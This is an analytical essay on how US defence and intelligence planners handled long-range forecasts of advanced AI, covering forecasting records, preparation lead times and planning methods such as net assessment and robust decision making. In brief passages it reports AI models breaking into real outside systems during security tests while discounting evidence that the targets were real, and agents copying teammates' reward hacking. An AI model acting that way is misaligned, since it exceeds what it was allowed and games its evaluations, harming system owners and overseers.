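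Officials cited political bias as well as cost. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quoted Gabbard's letter to staff, in which she accused the group and a council of outside advisers of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". Her office acknowledged in a fact sheet that the group was meant to be the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting arm. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, officials said that a draft of the 2025 edition had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials offered another explanation, that the draft's findings on climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels.

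Paul Pillar, who once served on the council, called the decision censorship in his column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, reposted by QOSHE. He pointed out that the new edition was already in draft when Gabbard stopped it, and that earlier editions had warned of pandemics and rising migration.

Because the draft is still unpublished, outsiders can't judge whether it was biased. If it was, Gabbard could have sent it back for revision or replaced its writers. Closing the group went further than one bad draft required, and it ended the group's forecasts on every other subject, including AI. Readers of the *Global Trends* series could see its assumptions and argue with them, which they can't do with a classified assessment.

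The group has not come back. By mid-2026 Gabbard had left, and her temporary successor, Bill Pulte, was announcing further dismissals, though *Estimating the estimators*, a newsletter on intelligence history, noted doubts about how many had happened. Some of the units Gabbard accused of partisanship now work within the National Intelligence Council under new instructions. A few people there may still study the 2040s, but there is no sign of a new edition.

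Congress required the Pentagon to look further ahead in the same year that the administration closed the two offices with the most practice at it. These closures matter for the Pentagon's steering committee on AI because it has no staff of its own. A strong Office of Net Assessment could have compared American and Chinese prospects for the committee, and the futures group could have supplied scenarios.

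### When long-range work succeeded

The Pentagon's best long-range studies began with ample money and a broad subject. In 1946 the Army Air Forces (the US Air Force from 1947) started RAND with about $10 million left over from wartime research, a large sum for the time, and asked it to study intercontinental warfare in general. RAND's researchers did not have to justify each idea separately. That arrangement later let Wohlstetter change the question he had been given about bases.

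Studies of long-term strategy have not always needed much time. In the summer of 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower gave three teams about six weeks to develop rival long-term strategies towards the Soviet Union, which they then argued for in front of him and his senior officials. They had less time than RAND had for its 2019 review of military AI, but Eisenhower had asked the question himself, could act on the answer, and wanted to hear the disagreements.

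Precision weapons took longer. In May 1972 American aircraft with laser-guided bombs knocked out a bridge in North Vietnam that had survived hundreds of earlier attacks. From 1973 to 1975, DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored a study of technologies that could give a president alternatives to massive nuclear attack. Wohlstetter led one of its panels. The group concluded that ordinary explosives could replace nuclear weapons for some purposes if they landed close enough to the target.

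The sponsors who asked this strategic question could also pay for the technology. Later in the decade Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, and William Perry, his research chief, funded sensors, stealth aircraft and guided missiles to offset the Soviet Union's larger army. Soviet officers wrote in their journals about what this might lead to, and Marshall's staff read those journals. In a 1992 assessment for the Office of Net Assessment, Krepinevich treated precision weapons, sensors and computers as the start of a revolution in warfare, and argued that the armed forces would have to reorganise to benefit from it.

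Despite these successes, long-range study is difficult. In January 1988 a government commission that Wohlstetter co-chaired published a strategy for the next twenty years. The commission was right about the growing importance of precision weapons, but it did not foresee that the Soviet Union would dissolve within four years.

The nuclear and precision studies had several advantages that a study of general AI lacked in 2016. The technology had already worked, at Hiroshima and in Vietnam, so nobody could dismiss it as science fiction. There was one main enemy, and analysts could count its bombers and tanks. Senior officials wanted the answers, and the researchers had secure places to work for years at a time. By late 2026 AI is much closer to meeting the first two conditions, since capable systems are in daily use and China is an obvious rival, though its progress is harder to measure than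 a number of tanks. Secure places for long-term research, however, have become harder to find. Krepinevich wrote his 1992 assessment in an office that reported directly to the secretary of defence, and that office's successor no longer appears to do so.

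## Was it a mistake to set the long term aside?

The advisers and officials who set general AI aside in 2016 made both a forecast and a plan, and the two need to be judged separately. A plan can be sensible or unwise whether or not the forecast behind it turns out right. A homeowner who cancels her fire insurance because a fire is unlikely will probably be right about the fire, but she has still made a poor decision.

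### The forecasts

White House officials thought it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But it was too confident given the evidence officials had at the time. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council reported that experts' dates for general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 is well within the 20 years. The council also cited a survey, which MIRI quoted in its commentary, in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. Those researchers could hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036, only four years earlier.

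The council's footnote also explains the caution. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. Early forecasts of machine translation were also far too hopeful. Officials were right to want to avoid that mistake, but a wide range of dates would have described the evidence better than the late date they chose.

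JASON's finding is harder to fault because it covered only the signs present in 2016. But the panel looked for those signs mainly in the small field of AGI research, while the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came from deep learning, with far more data and computing power.

Allen and Chan did no better on general AI, which they also put several decades away, but they did much better on the effects of narrower systems. They expected forged audio and video good enough to damage trust, and in early 2024 criminals used faked video of senior colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million.

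They also expected hacking operations that no longer needed large skilled teams, and this has partly come true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. But the thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 still did a lot of work by hand. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, they spent months preparing and held sham job interviews, as well as hijacking an AI tool.

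### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Experts were most badly wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem like the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, roughly 29 years away, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

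AI has also become useful for attacking codes. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Specialists had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing, which a small company could afford, let alone an intelligence agency.

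The results in AI research are more mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's improvement. The models could run experiments well enough but had trouble finding a good new idea.

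So AI probably still falls short of general AI as the White House defined it. But an official who relied on the forecast would have been badly surprised by the past three years, because AI did not need to meet that definition to find flaws in codes or break into networks.

### How expert opinion moved

Surveys suggest what a well-informed official could have believed at different times. The medians for 2022 and 2023 come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The newest large survey in the table is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

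| Survey | Group | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by the White House in 2016 | AI researchers | Human-level general AI | About 2040 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| April to May 2026 | AI experts | AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

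The dates do not move steadily closer, partly because the surveys asked different people about different events. The median date among AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The 2026 question is stricter than it may seem. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Most of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists.

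The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. This is approximate because it combines two medians, but "very unlikely" no longer describes the view of even this fairly cautious group.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain if machines would already be better at everything. Respondents may have been thinking of law, custom and cost, or they may not have considered the questions carefully.

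Experts still disagree when they think more carefully. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected more than 460,000 words of reasoning from experts in its first three surveys, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of those surveyed in 2025 gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it no more than 30%.

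Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters were further off than AI experts, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd had a stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, but he had underestimated progress too. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

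Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. But a planner deciding on a warship or a treaty needs to know about the next 20 years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and concluded that none was especially reliable on general AI.

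Some forecast timelines have become much shorter since the spring. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded in November to an estimate by the testing group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his co-authors now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will be an AI that a company would choose over the best human team for AI research. In August the most bullish of them gave this an even chance of happening before 2029.

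Moving a forecast that far in three months shows how sensitive it is to one uncertain measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected similar revisions by other writers but also noted many sceptics. An official in December 2026 hears forecasts from serious people as far apart as 2027 and 2050.

### Would the right policies have been the same?

White House officials had an answer for people who thought their forecast was wrong. They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified. If so, an error in the forecast would do little harm. The argument needs at least four premises:

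- The dangers of advanced AI are mostly larger versions of problems that AI already causes, so solving today's problems prepares the government for later ones.
- A modest programme of long-term research can cover whatever is left.
- No other preparation has to begin before the danger is clear.
- Officials will recognise the danger when it approaches, and will act on it.

Many specialists agreed with the conclusion. Bundy (2017), in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, approved of setting superintelligence aside and repeated the point that immediate actions should be the same either way. But he complained that the report did not highlight the mismatch between how quickly AI causes disruption and how slowly societies adjust. He was referring to jobs, but a society that adjusts slowly has to start early for other kinds of disruption too.

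The premise about today's problems has held up fairly well. Better testing and computer security would have been useful in 2016 and would be even more useful now. In the incidents Anthropic described, an ordinary mistake in setting up a test let the models reach the internet. The models also discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, a less familiar problem that made the incidents worse.

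The White House's premise about research has held up better than its critics might expect. In a response to the government's request for information, which MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four topics that researchers could start on at once. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 this was largely a long-term concern. In November 2026 Sumer Vaid reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Research meant for a distant problem proved relevant to a current one, which supports the White House's decision to recommend it.

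Some policies, however, were not the same in both cases. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, argued within weeks that officials had made weak recommendations on openness because they underestimated the technology. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and the government to look for powerful systems abroad as it looks for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These measures would make little sense for software that recommends films, but they are at least worth studying if AI might decide the balance of power. Detection in particular would take years to set up, and Senator Banks was still asking how to do it in March 2026.

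### Lead time and warning time

The two remaining premises, that other preparations can wait and that officials will see the danger coming, depend on time. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes at least as far ahead as the preparation takes. If L is the lead time, W is the warning time, and D is the time officials spend arguing about whether the warning is real, then a government that waits will be late by:

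delay = L + D − W

Suppose a preparation takes twelve years and the warning comes four years before the preparation is needed. The government finishes eight years late if officials agree at once, and nine years late if they argue for a year first.

Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the government can start preparing too late. Suppose general AI arrives in 2036, the earliest date that White House officials thought at all likely, and the need to prepare becomes clear four years before that. Twelve years of preparation starting in 2032 would end in 2044. To be ready by 2036, the government would have had to start in 2024, when many experts would have called general AI's arrival speculative.

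Four years is about the time from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2026. In that period, AI went from a chatbot that often failed at arithmetic to systems that produce proofs of famous theorems. Several preparations relevant to security take longer than four years.

| Preparation | Began | Complete | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace encryption that quantum computers could break | 2016 | 2035 (US target) | 19 years |
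| Agree international rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Late 2028 at the earliest | 15 years |
| Bring a new Pentagon system into use | First comparison of options | Ready for use | 91 months on average, as CNA reported in 2017 |
| Build an advanced chip factory in Arizona | 2020 | Late 2024 | More than 4 years |

The date for autonomous weapons is optimistic. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that after 13 years of discussion governments had agreed to start developing rules and had given experts two years to write them. Nobody has decided whether the rules will be binding.

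Encryption is the most useful comparison because the same government faced a similar problem in the same year and reached the opposite conclusion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards for federal agencies. In its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (April 2016), NIST noted that some experts expected quantum computers able to break common encryption within about 20 years. NIST did not know whether they were right, but the existing system had taken almost two decades to put in place, so it decided to start replacing that system regardless of exactly when such computers would arrive.

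Cryptographers use a rule named after the mathematician Michele Mosca to decide when to start replacing encryption that a future machine could break. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the machine is z years away. If x + y is greater than z, an enemy could copy encrypted data and use the machine to read it while it must still be secret. If data must stay secret for 10 years and the replacement takes 15, the work has to begin at least 25 years before the machine exists.

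NIST asked for new encryption methods in December 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In December 2026 The Record reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. If NIST had waited for such news before asking for new methods, and then worked at the same pace, agencies would have had no new standards to switch to until about 2034.

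A NIST scientist co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the White House report on AI, so its members had access to the reasoning. But the quantum problem was much better defined. Mathematicians had known since 1994 how a quantum computer would break the codes, and they knew roughly what a replacement had to do. Nobody in 2016 could have written an equally clear list of preparations for general AI.

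### Did anyone see it coming?

President Barack Obama stated the premise about warning in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He supported looking for signs of general AI and said that if it took three to five decades, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

AI researchers had told White House officials which signs to look for. One was a system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person. Another was a single method that could do work that had previously required several. A third was progress on particular technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a machine applies what it learned in one task to others.

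GPT-3 arguably provided two of these signs in 2020, because a single model could do several kinds of work. The house-cleaning robot had not arrived, so the evidence was mixed. Still, officials had about six years of warning before the end of 2026, though such warning is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what the signs mean. The Congressional Research Service left its forecast unchanged.

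A government that waits for experts to agree may have less time to prepare. In 2016 the main association of AI researchers told the White House that most of them were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Ten years later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In another survey, reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at one in ten or higher. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked in the Defense Department. People who agree to answer such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, so the exact shares matter less than the shift towards concern.

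By the time many experts wanted the option of slowing AI progress, nobody had built the tools to do it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Such tools might include ways to check that a rival company or country has slowed down, which would take a long time to design and longer to negotiate. A small group could have started designing them in 2016 without believing that general AI was near.

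### The case for concentrating on the present

Defenders of the near-term studies can accept most of this and still think the studies were right. Their best argument is that the forecasts were so bad. If experts missed the date of a mathematical breakthrough by 27 years, an official in 2016 had no way to know which long-term dangers to prepare for. She might have spent ten years preparing for game-playing machines like AlphaGo, then found that the important systems learned from text. That work would also have taken some of the few people in government who understood AI away from problems that were certain to matter.

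Those problems were serious, and the GAO found in its 2026 audit that many still are. A military that can't test its own AI is in trouble whether general AI arrives in 2027 or 2070. The Pentagon's responsible AI office has three people, and it would be odd to have them study the effects of AI in 2045 while those problems remain.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan added a stronger version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and on open-ended work. They want governments to reform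 institutions and make society more resilient, both of which officials can begin now without a forecast.

Good evidence supports this. Todd, who thought most forecasts were too slow, found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The number of recorded computer security flaws more than doubled in 2026, but Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of them.

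Slow institutions lengthen the time needed to prepare as well as the warning time. If the Pentagon needs ten years to make good use of a new kind of AI, it may also need ten years to learn to defend against one, and an attacker may not have to wait for any institution to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cited a count of 217 AI-discovered flaws marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software. AI had sped up the search, but people still had to do most of the repairs. Kapoor and his co-authors recommend institutional reform, which is among the slowest kinds of preparation, so their view is a poor reason for waiting.

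Forecasts about AI have been badly wrong in both directions. Simon expected a chess program to take 10 years and it took 40, while researchers in 2024 expected a mathematical result to take 29 years and it took two. Errors this large are a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates, rather than to focus on the near term as if the late dates were right.

The shortage of experts is a better objection, and it does limit how much long-term work a government could have done. But studying how general AI would affect alliances or deterrence mainly requires strategists and historians, with some technical help, so it need not take many test engineers away from their work. Most slow preparations also begin with a cheap stage. If a twelve-year preparation consists of eight years of research, training and drafting followed by four years of expensive construction, the government can do the first stage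 early and postpone the construction. It would then need only four years' warning to finish on time.

Another reason to wait is that advanced AI might help with the preparations. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discussed when people could leave a problem for such systems to solve, and when the problem would arise too early or the opportunity would close too soon. In the twelve-year example, AI that did research four times as fast would cut the first stage from eight years to two. The whole preparation would still take six years, two more than the warning allows, and the government would need to have that AI already when the warning came. AI is also unlikely to speed up a treaty negotiation as much, because the other side has to agree.

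It was reasonable for the Pentagon to put most of its effort in 2016 into AI it could buy and test. But it was a mistake to put almost none into the slow, cheap early work, or into the large effects of narrow AI, which Allen and Chan could describe without knowing when general AI would come. The White House did better on this than the Pentagon's advisers, since it recommended long-term research and monitoring progress toward milestones.

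People still disagree about how much that early work would have achieved. Bostrom's research topics have aged well, but people remember them for that reason, and many other proposals from 2016 look irrelevant now. The disagreement about speed may be easier to settle. If Lifland and his co-authors are right, AI will take over most AI research in 2027, and a government that starts a twelve-year preparation now will be far too late. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right that progress on open-ended work will remain much slower than in mathematics, the government may have time to finish. Tests like Epoch AI's, in which models tried to invent a better training method, could help show which view is right, provided testers can keep finding methods that the newest models have not already read about.

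## How can planners analyse a future that they cannot forecast?

A defence ministry must set its budget every year, even if nobody knows how capable AI will be in 2040. Since the early Cold War, researchers, many of them at RAND, have developed ways to plan without a reliable forecast. Some of these methods help planners describe a problem or find the weak points in a plan, and others help them choose between plans and decide when to change the one they chose.

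Imagine a medium-sized country whose defence ministry is dividing up its equipment budget for the next ten years. It is considering three plans:

- spend everything on present platforms, meaning ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles like those it already has
- go all-in on advanced AI, and cancel most of those purchases to pay for data centres, autonomous weapons and people to run them
- buy most of the platforms but keep about a tenth of the money for hedges, which are preparations that would pay off if AI became far more capable

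Planners might hedge against an uncertain future with engineers who can test AI, ships with spare electrical power for more computers, and weapons that still work when the network fails.

### Comparing the rivals

Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, developed net assessment in the early 1970s, first on the White House's National Security Council staff and then at the Pentagon. The essay *Surviving and shaping long term competitions* traces the idea to the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union was building up its forces and the United States could not hope to overpower it. American analysts needed a way to think about a rivalry that might last for decades.

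In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) compared the "net" in "net assessment" to the "net" in "net profit". Just as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, a net assessor combines what both sides are doing to see where the competition is heading. Governments often keep that information in separate departments. In the 1950s, for example, RAND overestimated the threat from Soviet bombers because its analysts did not know that many of the bombers' engines would probably fail over the Arctic. A few intelligence officers knew, but secrecy rules prevented them from saying so.

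Bracken called net assessment a practice, with skills that people can improve, so it has no official list of steps. But an assessment usually goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a competition, such as submarines against the forces that hunt them.
2. Follow the trends on both sides over ten or twenty years.
3. Study how each side's organisations actually behave.
4. Look for asymmetries, meaning important differences in how the two sides compete.
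5. Report the emerging problems and opportunities, and leave the choice of strategy to policymakers.

Planners need to study long periods because yearly changes can look small. Bracken noted that China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later. Studying a rival's organisations also helps planners avoid treating the rival as a single clever strategist. The Soviet Union gave a disproportionate share of its defence money to design bureaus with prestige or political influence, so an analyst who assumed that every Soviet weapon reflected a careful strategy would often have been wrong.

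Marshall used an asymmetry to argue for new American bombers. The Soviet Union had very long borders and spent heavily on defending them against air attack. As long as the United States maintained a strong bomber force, Soviet leaders would probably keep buying radars and interceptors, which could not attack American territory.

A net assessment for the imaginary ministry might start by comparing how quickly each side can put a new AI model to use. Suppose the ministry takes seven years to get one into combat units and its main rival takes two. Access to a better model would then do little good by itself, and the ministry should spend first on testing, installation and training. The assessment might also show that the rival's generals do not let junior officers or machines make decisions. That could give the ministry an advantage even if the rival had better AI.

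The diagnosis can only be as accurate as the information it is based on, and AI is harder to count than bombers. Even with a good diagnosis, the ministry would still have to choose a strategy.

Even a brief study of a question can be worthwhile if nobody else has studied it. Bracken recalled that in the 1970s the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told Pentagon officials that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn replied that he had assigned two junior people to the question for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Pentagon had given it.

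### Writing several futures

Kahn also helped invent scenario planning, at RAND in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell later adapted it for business. Planners start with a decision they have to make and list the forces that could affect the result. Some of these are nearly certain. Anyone who could be a 20-year-old recruit in 2045, for instance, is already alive. Planners combine the uncertain forces into a few consistent scenarios and include the nearly certain ones in all of them. They then test each plan against every scenario and note early signs that a particular scenario is coming true.

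*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) retold a well-known case from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario team. Shell was deciding whether to build a multibillion-dollar platform at the Troll gas field, off Norway. The price of gas depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to limit the Soviet share of their market to 35%. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy, opened up to the West and drove the price down. They also listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not yet in power.

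Finding this scenario plausible was enough for Shell to take some cheap precautions. It worked harder to cut the cost of the platform and avoided paying high prices for new fields and other oil companies. After oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

Schwartz was describing his own team's success, and there was no way to compare it with how Shell would have done without scenarios. Dewar and his co-authors admitted the same problem with their own method. They wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan for years can't prove it either unless a competing plan is followed at the same time.

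The imaginary ministry could use three scenarios for the early 2040s. In the slow future, AI has improved but mainly helps people operate familiar kinds of forces. In the fast shared future, AI does most military planning, weapons design and hacking, and several states have it. In the fast future with one leader, a single state gets this AI several years before anyone else.

The ministry needs two futures with fast AI progress because who has the AI could matter as much as how capable it is, as in the British and Canadian scenarios. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios about general AI and the world order. They differ largely in how centralised its development is and in whether the United States, its rivals or neither gain from it.

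Vivid stories can mislead planners because people often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, but each added detail is another thing that could be wrong. If a scenario contains five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Planners can also easily prepare too much for one familiar future. Winkler, Marler and colleagues (2019) noted in *Reflections on the Future of Warfare and Implications for Personnel Policies* that before Vietnam the American armed forces had expected their next war to be a large one against the Soviet Union in Europe. This was the riskiest possibility, but preparing for it drew attention away from the kind of war they fought.

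Knowing about this mistake does not prevent it. In 2011 Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, told army cadets that since Vietnam the Pentagon had "never once gotten it right" when predicting its next war. But Winkler and colleagues pointed out that Gates had himself cancelled weapons that were of little use in Iraq and Afghanistan, which set back preparations for a conflict with a major power.

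### What a plan takes for granted

Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for Army 21, an exercise in which the US Army looked as far as 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating trends, but this became much less useful when the Soviet bloc collapsed. The RAND team started with the Army's existing plan and looked for the assumptions it depended on.

| Step | What planners do | Example for the imaginary ministry |
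|---|---|---|
| Important assumptions | Find beliefs that would force a large change of plan if they were wrong | Warships' computers will be secure enough for the ships to fight |
| Vulnerabilities | Look for plausible events that would make an assumption fail within the planning period | AI finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them |
| Signposts | Choose events or thresholds that would clearly show the assumption becoming weaker | Results of regular attempts to break into a test system |
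| Shaping actions | Try to stop the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be better | Pay suppliers to find and repair flaws faster |
| Hedging actions | Prepare now in case it fails anyway | Fit controls that work without the network |

The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine of September 1990, 15 stated openly and eight implicit. The Army assumed, for instance, that it would fight alongside other countries. The team did not count this assumption as important, because fighting alone would not have changed the Army's operations much. The Army also assumed, without writing it down, that American long-range weapons would keep working well, and the plan would have been in serious trouble if they had not.

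To find out what might go wrong, the team recruited 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them Army officers, and asked them to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep and having to work out what the Army was now for. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. A person who asks whether the United Nations has a capable army, for example, has thought of something that could upset the plan, without having to predict it. The participants revised their questions over three rounds, and 14 people finished.

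The team chose four vulnerable assumptions to examine in detail. For each one, officers at a three-day workshop imagined a world in which it had failed. In one of these worlds, the United Nations had taken over international peacekeeping and the US Army spent most of its time at home. Participants redesigned the Army around only three to five combat divisions, with reservists for domestic work. They decided that they preferred this world, but they could not find a single event that would clearly show it was arriving. Signposts were easier to choose for technology, because a rival usually has to test a weapon before using it.

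The United Nations did not take over, but the unwritten assumption that long-range weapons will be effective had partly failed by 2023, a little over 30 years after the exercise began. That year, Russian jamming made American satellite-guided shells so inaccurate that Ukraine largely stopped firing them. This is a respectable result for an exercise that wasn't meant to predict anything, although the assumption was broad enough that it was likely to fail somewhere.

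The method works badly on plans that avoid hard choices. When the RAND team tried it on an Army list of desirable equipment with no cost limit, the assumptions they found were too general to be useful. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had a similar problem with Force XXI, the Army's redesign programme, because the plan was incomplete. They had to add a step to connect its assumptions about the future with its recommended actions. An AI strategy that promises to adopt everything useful would be just as hard to examine.

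Planners also examine the assumptions separately. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations, so the RAND team advised against considering them together except in special cases. Advanced AI may well be such a case, because the same system might break codes, find submarines and design new missiles, causing several assumptions to fail at once.

### Testing plans against many futures

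Computers can check far more combinations than a workshop can. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper recalled that robust decision making began at RAND in the early 1990s, when Lempert was working on climate change and Popper on eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to learn something useful about future wars from imperfect computer models.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, noted that the poor record of long-term prediction had discouraged policymakers from looking more than a few months or years ahead. They wanted planners to stop asking what the future would bring and ask instead which actions today would serve their long-term interests. The process has five main steps:

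1. People propose a plan and decide what would count as success.
2. They build a simple model of how the plan's results depend on things they do not know.
3. A computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those unknowns.
4. It then searches for a simple description of the cases in which the plan fails.
5. People use that description to improve the plan, often by adding a rule for changing course, and repeat the test.

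A robust plan does reasonably well in most of these futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Lempert (2015) called the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination" and wanted it to help people discuss a problem, "not to dictate conclusions". *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as combining assumption-based planning, scenarios, decision analysis and computer modelling.

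A very small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the imaginary ministry thinks that an important preparation could take anything from one to ten years, and that the warning could also last anything from one to ten years. In whole years, that gives 100 combinations. Officials will also argue for a year before they start. The ministry finishes late whenever the argument and the preparation together take longer than the warning lasts, which happens in 55 of the 100 combinations.

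If the ministry does up to four years of the work in advance, it finishes late in only 21 of the 100 cases. In all 21, the full preparation takes at least four years longer than the warning lasts, so planners should look for the preparations most likely to overrun the warning by that much. The result does not mean that the ministry has a 21% chance of being late, because nobody has shown that the 100 cases are equally likely.

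Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts, and in 2016 RAND applied it to the mix of munitions that the Pentagon should buy. Those planners had decent models of rivers and bombing campaigns, but there is no comparable model of how AI's abilities turn into military power. A computer can vary only the factors that someone has included in the model. No public study appears to have used the full method to divide a defence budget between existing platforms and advanced AI.

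### Dividing the money

A much simpler calculation can still help the ministry think about its three plans. The table gives each plan an invented score out of 100 in each future, along with its regret, which is the gap between that score and the best available plan's score in the same future.

| Plan | Slow future | Fast, shared | Fast, one leader | Regrets, in the same order | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
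| Present platforms only | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0, 60, 80 | 80 |
| All-in on advanced AI | 50 | 90 | 80 | 50, 0, 0 | 50 |
| Platforms plus hedges | 90 | 70 | 55 | 10, 20, 25 | 25 |

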